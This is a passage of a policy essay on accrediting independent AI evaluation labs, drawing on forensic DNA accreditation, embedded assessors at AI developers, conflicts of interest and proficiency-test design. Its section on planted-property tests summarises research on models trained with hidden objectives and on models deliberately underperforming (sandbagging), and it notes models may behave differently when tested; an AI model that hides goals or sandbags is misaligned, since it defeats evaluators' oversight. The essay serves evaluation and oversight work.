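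A useful scope would therefore name both the subject and the method. The lab's certificate might cover "tests of AI agents on simulated computer networks" and exclude biology. If the lab later hired two virologists, it could apply to add expert-marked biology questions. It would need another extension for uplift studies, because recruiting volunteers, dividing them into groups and supervising their work takes different skills from marking a model's answers.

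Labs can also combine their skills. RAND's *Canary* describes a project in which METR contributes its experience testing autonomous AI and RAND, a research institute, contributes policy research. The project includes biosecurity work. If two accredited labs write a joint report, it should state which lab was responsible for each result, and the accreditor should check that each result falls within that lab's scope of accreditation.

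The scope of accreditation would need regular review even if the staff stayed the same. The network warns evaluators about "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them. A lab accredited for a set of hacking tasks in January might need harder ones by June. Accreditors could let labs replace tasks within an approved method, and could inspect the replacements afterwards. A full reassessment each time would leave labs using obsolete tests while they waited.

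### The developer holds the sample

A crime laboratory has the DNA sample, decides how to test it, can take extra time over a difficult mixture, and doesn't need the suspect's permission to report the result. An evaluator of an unreleased model depends on the developer for access to the model, freedom to choose the tests, extra time, and permission to report the results.

Charnock and colleagues group the developer's choices into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels.

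| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator can also see some internal data and train the model further | Substantial | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

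Deeper access can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Suppose a model gives a short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each piece of text and calculate how likely the dangerous answer is. Further training may also bring out an ability that the model rarely shows. Black-box access also varies, because some developers provide a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

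The information a developer gives an evaluator matters for similar reasons. A developer might disclose only the subjects it removed from the training data, or let the evaluator search the data. It might merely confirm that an outside result agrees with its own, as OpenAI once did for METR, or hand over its full internal test reports. An evaluator who knows only that the results agree can't tell whether both teams made the same mistake.

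Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Charnock and colleagues find that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version people eventually use may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

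Although accreditation can't give evaluators better access, it can stop them from claiming more than their access supports. The standard could set a minimum level of access and time for each method in a lab's scope. If a method requires training the model further and the developer allows only prompting, the lab could still publish its findings, but without the accreditation mark. DNA laboratories work under a similar restriction when a sample falls outside the limits of their validation studies. Withholding the mark would give developers who want an accredited report a reason to grant the required access.

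### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, gives several reasons for wanting this. A model may cause harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the finished model can't show.

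Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

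A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Two of them have published some of their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
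|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

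OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An accreditor should require this list in every report, since it takes little work to produce and shows readers what the evaluator could not examine.

The rule on internal-only models is a bigger problem. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing about it, even though Apollo Research's main argument for embedding is that harm can occur before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it, so a serious warning could reach people with authority over the company.

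Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of this. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but welcomes the pilots because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Six weeks inside a company should reveal more than a week of prompting from outside, but calling it employee-level access would mislead readers about what the assessors saw.

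Access to evidence also does not guarantee permission to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was entitled to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

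Readers of that report know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. An accreditor's assessors could read a sample of the evaluator's unredacted reports under a confidentiality agreement and check whether the evidence supported the published conclusions. DNA auditors already read confidential case files without publishing them. Developers would have to agree to this access in their contracts with evaluators.

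### The developers' security case

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with a model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that a leaked list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards would help attackers. Even the word probabilities in the earlier example can reveal design details, such as the model's size. An evaluator who works for several developers may also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders takes time from the developer's staff, who may be busy preparing the same model for release.

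Anthropic similarly argues for keeping some evidence private because it could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

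Security and commercial secrecy deserve different treatment because publishing a method for defeating a safeguard could endanger the public, while publishing how much faster a company does research mainly helps its competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors could also endanger the public, but a developer could use that argument to justify hiding almost anything. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which accepts redactions to protect intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety, provided the redaction process has a time limit.

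Many security risks are manageable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists possible controls, including company-managed devices, background checks, activity logs, and limits on what evaluators can open and copy. But if the developer owns the laptop and can read or delete the evaluator's notes, it may learn about a criticism before the evaluator has finished checking it. The paper suggests that one option is for a third party to hold the notes in escrow. This would also give an accreditor a copy that neither side could alter.

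Accreditation could make developers more willing to grant evaluators access. Each developer now has to judge for itself whether an evaluator can keep information confidential. If an accreditor had already inspected the evaluator's devices, staff checks and storage, the developer could rely on that inspection and spend less time negotiating. The developer would also find it harder to cite security as a reason for refusing an evaluator that had passed.

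### Independence and pay

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contrasts this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

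AEF-1 would not settle these concerns. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares it with the rules that medical and scientific journals use and finds several gaps:

- **Past and future jobs.** Evaluators must disclose whether anyone on the team currently works for the developer or its direct competitors. The question misses people who have just left the developer or are discussing a job there. The journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.
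- **Competitors.** A developer may not control its own evaluator, but AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.
- **Donors.** An evaluator's funders may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

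The first gap has already mattered. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the research assessment, but METR correctly answered "no" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have volunteered a fact that the checklist did not ask for. A less candid evaluator could have complied fully with AEF-1 without disclosing the talks.

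The standard could easily close these gaps by requiring disclosures that cover the past four years, current job talks, close relatives, competitors and major donors. Deciding what should follow from a disclosure is harder. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a four-year ban could leave some labs without enough qualified staff. American heart associations allow an expert with a relevant conflict to join the discussion but not to vote on the recommendations it affects. A former OpenAI employee could likewise help design a test of an OpenAI model while somebody else reviewed the results and signed the report. Anyone negotiating for a job with the developer should leave the project, since they can postpone either the talks or the work.

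AI evaluators also face a payment problem that public crime laboratories largely avoid, because suspects don't pay for their own DNA tests. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter opposes any reward that depends on the findings, along with other significant business between the evaluator and the developer. Transluce goes further by accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. But an evaluator that refuses developers' money needs donors, and donations can be unpredictable or come from people who own shares in AI companies.

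Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the initial money. Pooling the money would weaken the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's verdict. The fund would work better if people outside the industry distributed the money and if developers committed their contributions several years ahead, so that they could not cut the whole fund after a year of unwelcome reports.

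Even a well-funded evaluator with no personal ties to the developer may soften a report because it wants to be invited back. Disclosure forms can't remove this incentive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of who controls the model, the computing power and the right to publish, as well as who the evaluators are. It recommends written access terms that last several years. An accreditor could read the contract before approving a lab's work, and withhold its mark from the report if the contract let the developer end access over findings it disliked.

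## Designing proficiency tests for AI evaluators

An accreditor can read an AI evaluator's records and contracts and still not know whether its staff get the right answers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar et al., November 2026) argues for checking this with proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories take. Evaluators would have to show that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Where feasible, organisers would hide the tests in routine work. Accredited providers would run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard that already applies to providers of DNA proficiency tests.

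Kalkar and colleagues also suggest a professional credential that evaluators would renew periodically, and they would make an organisation's approval depend on its staff holding it. Grants for proficiency testing could come from a fund that AI developers would have to pay into. These grants might reduce the commercial pressure on test providers to make tests easier.

The proposal does not settle what evaluators would be tested on or how to mark their answers. A DNA test provider knows whose blood went into each tube, but nobody can be as certain of what an AI model can do, because the abilities it shows depend on how skilfully someone elicits them.

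### Three possible samples

An organiser could give evaluators a frozen model, which nobody can update during the test. It could train a model to have a particular ability or flaw and see whether evaluators find it. Or it could give evaluators no model, only transcripts of finished tests, some with the wrong score.

| | Frozen model | Model with a planted property | Transcripts with planted errors |
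|---|---|---|---|
| Skill tested | Running a test correctly and drawing out what the model can do | Finding something that nobody has pointed out | Reading logs and noticing wrong scores |
| Source of the right answer | Results from experienced teams | The organiser's training, confirmed by a second team | The organiser's list of altered scores, checked by experts |
| How it could leak | The tasks become public, or labs compare scores | Labs share which models are suspect, or learn to recognise signs of extra training | Somebody passes on the answers, or labs recognise reused transcripts |
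| Main cost | Reference teams' time | Building and checking the models, and weeks of work for each lab | Experts' time to agree on the answers |

### Testing the same frozen model

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, makes a convenient fixed test sample because no developer has to grant access. Government institutes have already worked together to test such models, but they did so to improve their methods, not to grade one another.

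The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a network of government institutes that has since been renamed, began with a pilot on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each gave the model the same set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, more than five points from another institute's. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

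Faults in a capable team's set-up had led it to underestimate the model by six points. The comparison exposed those faults, as a proficiency test should.

The pilot's reading test shows the risk of letting labs choose their own prompts. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and scored 82.7%. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and scored 77.5% and 73.3%. The average was 77.8%. A test that treated the average as the correct answer would have rated the US team, which got the most out of the model, slightly less accurate than the UK team, which got the least. For a dangerous capability, the highest genuine score usually matters most.

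An organiser should therefore run two separate exercises. In one, every lab uses the same prompts, settings and limits, and a score that is too high or too low suggests a mistake. In the other, each lab tries to get the best performance it can from the model within a fixed budget, and only a low score counts against it. The target would be the best score that an experienced reference team could reach and repeat. If a lab beats the target, the organiser should read its transcripts for signs that the model cheated. If there are none, the target was too low. The guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science supports this division, advising evaluators always to keep the scoring the same but letting them adapt prompts to each model when they want to know what it can do.

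Even the exercise with fixed prompts needs tight control. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korea institutes. AI agents had to complete 12 routine tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, without revealing confidential information. The institutes used the same three models, marking criteria and AI grader, but each built its own testing software. The table shows how often the agents met every criterion for completing the task correctly, in 60 runs per model of the six tasks that Singapore designed.

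| Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B came first in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as Model B's in only about 1% of comparisons, so differences in testing software probably explain much of it. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake. An organiser who wants to find mistakes should therefore supply the testing software as well as the tasks.

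Test settings also affect results. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third and largest joint exercise, which included two sets of hacking tasks. On the easier set, one model's average score fell by about 39% when testers raised the temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0.55 to 1.15. The two models also solved about half of those tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at each task would have given unreliable results.

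The computing is affordable. The exercise allowed ten attempts at each of 119 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, so one model could use at most about 3 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $3,000, probably less than the staff time.

### Scoring a frozen model

Organisers of proficiency tests in other fields often score numerical results with ISO 13528, a standard on the statistics of such tests. The organiser sets an assigned value, which serves as the right answer, and an allowed standard deviation, which reflects how much competent labs may reasonably differ. Each lab then receives a z-score:

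z = (lab's result − assigned value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score outside that range is a warning signal, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is an action signal, which means the lab should look for a fault.

Suppose the assigned value is 0.62, meaning that the frozen model should solve 62% of the tasks, and the allowed standard deviation is 0.04. If a lab reports 0.50, its z-score is (0.50 − 0.62) ÷ 0.04 = −3.0, which is an action signal.

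Bad luck in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain the lab's low result. If each lab receives its own random selection of n independent tasks, the standard error from sampling alone is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ n), or about 0.034 for 200 tasks and 0.017 for 800. Even with 200 tasks, the lab's result is 3.5 standard errors too low.

For this test, 200 tasks are too few. Chance would take up about three-quarters of the variance the organiser allows, leaving little room for legitimate differences between labs, and about 2% of faultless labs would receive at least a warning. With 800 tasks, chance would take up less than a fifth, and hardly any faultless lab would get a warning. The tasks have to be genuinely different, since running the same 200 four times does not produce 800 independent ones. Giving every lab the same tasks would remove differences caused by which tasks each lab happened to get,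 but it would also make it easier for labs to compare answers.

The organiser needs the lab's transcripts to find the fault, because the z-score does not identify it. The lab may have cut off the model's reasoning, used a broken test environment or tested the wrong version of the model.

### Consensus among a few labs

DNA test providers can compare hundreds of participants, but the international network has only ten member institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines the roles of all ten in the network's three published joint exercises and finds no record of Canada or Kenya running a model. At most three institutes appear to have run the same test on the same model.

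With so few labs, a faulty one can shift the consensus enough to hide its own error. If two labs report 0.62 and a third reports 0.50, the average is 0.58, and the third lab's z-score against that average is only −2.0, which is acceptable. Using the median would solve the problem here, but not if two of the three labs had the same fault.

Shared faults are plausible because evaluators often use the same software and come from the same circles. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who warn of a "monoculture" among evaluators and developers' staff, who often have similar ideas about AI risk. If every team overlooks the same way of getting a model to show an ability, their agreement will make the wrong answer look reliable.

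Under a rule of thumb in ISO 13528, a consensus is precise enough if the uncertainty of the assigned value is less than 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation. When the assigned value is a robust average of results from p labs, its uncertainty is about 1.25 times the spread of those results, divided by √p. If that spread equals the allowed standard deviation, √p must exceed 1.25 ÷ 0.3, so the test needs at least 18 labs.

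Calculating the allowed standard deviation from the participants' results would make matters worse. One extreme result increases the ordinary standard deviation so much that, with ten or fewer labs, none can be three standard deviations from the average. A test that small could never produce an action signal, however wrong a lab was.

The organiser should instead fix both numbers before the round, using reference teams that are not taking part. Two or three teams would still not provide certainty, but they could spend longer on the model than participants do, read each other's transcripts and resolve their differences, as the three institutes did in the pilot.

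### Models with a planted property

An organiser can avoid relying on consensus by building the right answer into the model. For example, it might train a model to solve an invented kind of puzzle and hide the ability so that only a thorough investigation reveals it. The ability is harmless, but finding it takes some of the same skills as finding a dangerous one. The organiser could instead plant a flaw, such as a tendency to favour one side in a made-up dispute.

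Training a model to have a particular property does not always work, so a second team that knows what to look for must confirm that the property is present. This team should have the same access as the participants, since a test that nobody could pass is unfair. The round also needs models without the property. These should have had a similar amount of other training, or labs could learn to spot signs of recent training instead of the property itself.

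*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an undisclosed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the result suggests that a proficiency test should use the same level of access as the work it is meant to cover, because a lab that succeeds when it can examine a model's internal workings may fail with prompts alone.

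In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability in certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes caused false alarms by raising the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

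Both experiments aimed to test methods, not to certify the people using them. A certification round would need many more models. Suppose a weak lab detects a planted capability 80% of the time and a strong lab detects it 95% of the time. In a round with five planted models, the weak lab would find all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and the strong lab 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so a perfect score would not reliably distinguish them. By the method used earlier for DNA analysts, finding all five is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%.

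| Pass mark | Weak lab passes | Strong lab passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 20 out of 20 | 1% | 36% |
| 18 out of 20 | 21% | 92% |

A test with twenty models and a pass mark of 18 separates the two labs much better. Most strong labs would fail if a perfect score were required. The figures assume that each model is a separate challenge, so twenty versions of one puzzle would not be enough.

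The test also needs a pass mark for clean models, because a lab that flags every model will find all the planted ones. But a lab should not fail for a single false alarm. If each round includes five clean models, a lab that wrongly flags 10% of clean models will flag at least one in 41% of rounds.

Time is the main constraint. Even the AI Security Institute's standard tests take one to two weeks, and a lab can't give twenty models that much attention in one round. An organiser could spread the models over several rounds, although a lab's skill may change in the meantime. It could also allow a day or two per model, but this would favour labs that are good at quick checks over those good at long investigations.

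### Transcripts with planted errors

A proficiency test based on transcripts is much cheaper than one that requires access to a model. The organiser collects transcripts of real evaluation runs, changes some of the scores or leaves in some genuine mistakes, and asks each lab to find and explain the errors. This checks whether staff can tell when an evaluation has gone wrong, but not whether they can get a model to show an ability it has.

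The joint exercises could supply realistic errors for proficiency tests. In one hacking task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". Using a keyword search, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts at the easier set of hacking tasks and 40% of the other's. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so a lab would have to judge whether the fault caused the failure.

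In a subtler example from Baek and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems and leave out any sensitive details. It read only the titles and never opened the entries that contained the secrets. The AI grader marked its handling of the data as safe. A human reviewer thought the test had not measured the agent's safety, because the agent never saw anything it needed to protect. An evaluator who missed this could mistake the agent's incompetence for good behaviour.

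Some answers are matters of fact, such as whether a file was missing, but others depend on judgement. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two AI graders with human reviewers on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Some disputes were over whether a request was malicious or innocent. Baek and colleagues instead used specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained a password. In their samples, the AI grader agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The tasks and models were different, so better questions may explain only part of the improvement.

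Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages. Reviewers occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same item again, and most languages had only a few reviewers. An organiser should therefore have several experts mark each transcript separately, and score labs only on the items where the experts agree. Labs could discuss the disputed items afterwards as training.

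The transcripts should also match the lab's scope. The AI graders in the third exercise disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a good result on English transcripts would be weak evidence of the quality of a lab's work in those languages.

Reading transcripts takes time, but it is less work than investigating models. If each transcript takes ten minutes, 200 will take one person about 33 hours. Failed runs may take longer, since they averaged 133 messages in the hacking exercise, against 28 for successful ones. Labs should be allowed to search the transcripts with AI tools if they do so in their normal work, because the test is meant to measure that work. The organiser needs fresh transcripts for every round because old ones are easy to copy and pass on.

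### Hiding a test in routine work

The hidden tests that Kalkar and colleagues want would be hard to arrange if the test item were a whole model. An evaluator may have only a few developers as clients, so an unexpected model would stand out. Evaluators and developers' staff often know each other, so a casual remark could also reveal the test. An evaluator working in a developer's offices might search the company's internal records for the model and not find it.

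The developer would also have to maintain the cover story, as the police had to in the Illinois DNA study. But a developer has more at stake than a police force. It could warn an evaluator it liked that a test was coming, or give a critical one a model that was unusually hard to assess. If the evaluator believed it had found a real danger, it might alert the government, so at least one official would have to know about every hidden test and be ready to stop a false alarm.

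Hidden transcripts avoid most of these problems. The evaluator's quality manager could add altered transcripts to those that staff review during a real evaluation, much as quality staff in Houston add test samples to DNA casework. Only the reviewers would have to be unaware of the test, and the developer would not be involved. Two altered transcripts a month would give 24 results a year, more than most labs could get from planted models.

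The manager must remove the altered transcripts before anyone calculates the final score. The manager should also send the accreditor a sealed list of the tests in advance, to stop the lab from quietly dropping those it failed. Because the manager works for the lab and may want it to do well, the accreditor should supply some of the transcripts itself.

### A test round, step by step

The hypothetical round below is for labs seeking accreditation to test AI agents on simulated computer networks, and it uses all three kinds of sample. If three people at a lab each spent 15 working days on a round, two rounds a year would take 90 days of staff time. Small nonprofits would probably need grants from a common fund to take part.

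1. An accredited provider with no financial ties to AI developers or participating labs announces the round. It tells labs what access they will have, how much computing they may use and that they have 15 working days.

2. The provider prepares an open model with a large stock of new, private tasks, along with the software and prompts for running them. It also prepares ten smaller models, five of which have a harmless planted ability, and 200 transcripts, 20 of which have a wrong score. Labs do not learn how many models or transcripts the provider has altered.

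3. Two reference teams that are not competing work through the samples. They resolve their differences on the frozen model and agree on a score of 0.62. Even after the provider tells them what to look for, they cannot bring out one of the planted abilities, so the provider replaces that model. It also replaces any transcript on which they disagree.

4. The provider gives the accreditor a sealed copy of the answers and the scoring rules, including an allowed standard deviation of 0.04. Nobody can then adjust the rules to suit a favoured lab.

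5. The labs test the models on the provider's servers, which log everything they do. Each lab gets its own selection of 800 tasks and its own labels for the ten models, which makes it harder to swap answers. Staff record who did what, because a lab could otherwise give all the work to its best person.

6. Each lab submits its score for the frozen model with the statistical uncertainty, a list of suspect models with evidence, and its corrections to the transcripts. It may answer that the evidence is insufficient. The provider counts such answers separately, so that a lab can neither pass by declining every hard question nor gain by guessing.

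7. One lab scores the frozen model at 0.50, finds four of the five planted abilities, wrongly flags one clean model and corrects 17 of the 20 transcripts. The z-score of −3.0 starts an investigation. The results on the ten smaller models go on the lab's record, since five planted and five clean models are too few for a verdict.

8. The provider and the lab read the logs together and find that one of the lab's settings cut off the model's reasoning too early. The lab corrects the setting, reruns the tasks and gets 0.61. It then searches its earlier reports for the same fault and tells the developers whose models it may have underestimated. The accreditor lets it keep its accreditation but has it repeat the exercise on tasks it has not seen before.

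9. The provider publishes the results without the labs' names, sends the named results to the accreditor and retires the samples. After four rounds, each lab has a record on 20 planted and 20 clean models. A lab that has found fewer than 18 of the planted abilities, or has raised too many false alarms, loses accreditation for that kind of investigation until it passes a new test. It can continue the other work in its scope.

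## Where forensic standards do not fit AI systems

An AI evaluation lab could pass every proficiency test and still mislead the people who rely on it, for example by perfectly running hacking tasks that are a poor guide to real attacks. Forensic standards offer limited help here because scientists had largely established how to type DNA before Congress made accreditation compulsory. AI models also change faster than forensic methods, may behave differently when tested, and can do more when the user has better tools.

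### Valid methods and competent laboratories

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, reviewed methods for linking evidence to a person or object. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, separates two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if experiments by several groups show that it gives consistent and accurate results, with a measured error rate low enough for its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if a particular examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand.

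Accreditation and proficiency tests mainly provide evidence of validity as applied. PCAST concluded that they cannot replace evidence that a method works, and noted that pseudoscientific disciplines use them too. Bitemark examiners, for example, could write detailed procedures and accredit one another's laboratories. But in the few studies of their accuracy, false positive rates were typically above 10%, and examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

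Long experience is not enough to establish an error rate either. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to a rate of one in 11 million cases, based on the only mistake the bureau knew of. Later FBI studies found a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

PCAST found that DNA analysis was valid for samples from one person and for simple mixtures of two. It found that the analysis was not valid for complex mixtures when examiners interpreted them using their own judgement. Software did better, but studies had established its validity only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. By then, accreditation had been compulsory for laboratories in the national database for ten years. Accredited laboratories had therefore been reporting on complex mixtures without good evidence of how often their method gave the wrong answer.

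The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest organisation of US prosecutors, objected to the logic of PCAST's report, and PCAST (2017) responded to its critics in an addendum. Prosecutors had a practical reason for concern, since a strict validity test can keep evidence from a jury. PCAST said scientists should try to develop a valid method for analysing bitemarks before courts admitted the evidence, though it thought they were unlikely to succeed.

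AI regulators can't wait for a valid test the way courts can. A court that excludes bitemark evidence can still hear other evidence, but a developer with a finished model will either release it or hold it back, even if no valid test exists.

### What would validate a capability evaluation

When skilled evaluators can't get a model to do the test tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation, they infer that it probably can't do the dangerous thing either. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions behind this inference. The table applies them to the earlier example of an attack on a power company.

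| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | They test break-ins over the network, but the attacker uses the model to deceive an employee by phone |
| A model that fails the test tasks would also fail in a real attack | The model finds a route into the network that needs none of the skills in the test |
| Evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do | The attacker gives the model better tools than the evaluators did |

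Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse if they understood the threats as well as the attackers did. They saw no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find methods that no human would consider.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. For instance, developers may plan to stop when a model shows an early warning sign, such as a simpler version of a dangerous skill. This works only if the simpler skill always appears first, and long enough before the dangerous one for somebody to notice. Barnett and Thiergart found no rigorous evidence for either condition.

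Researchers could test the second assumption in the table by experiment. They might take 30 models that fail a set of capture-the-flag challenges and give each one to a team attacking a realistic copy of a company's network. If a team broke in with substantial help from its model, that model's test result would be a false negative. If no team did, the 95% upper bound on the false negative rate would be about 3/30, or 10%. The models would have to differ substantially from one another and include recent ones, since a test that works for weak models may not work for strong ones. Other research groups would also need to repeat the study.

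METR's time horizon is among the most closely examined AI measurements, and it shows how hard validation is. METR times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form, the fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

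Several analyses have tested how far the estimates depend on METR's choices:

- **The tasks.** When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models themselves had not changed.
- **The human times.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time was much steadier and changed by less than 10% in every variation.
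- **The shape of the curve.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A stable measurement may still be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas real work is messier.

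Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks can overstate what AI does in practice. People making safety decisions need evidence about the opposite error, in which a model does badly on the benchmark but well in a real attack. Researchers have much less of that evidence, partly because they can't ethically watch a real attack without trying to stop it.

Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to keep running evaluations even when the assumptions behind them were unproven, because a positive result can reveal a danger. But until somebody has validated a benchmark, a lab's certificate should cover only the lab's ability to run it, not the conclusion that a model with a low score is safe.

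### Two-year audits and models that change in months

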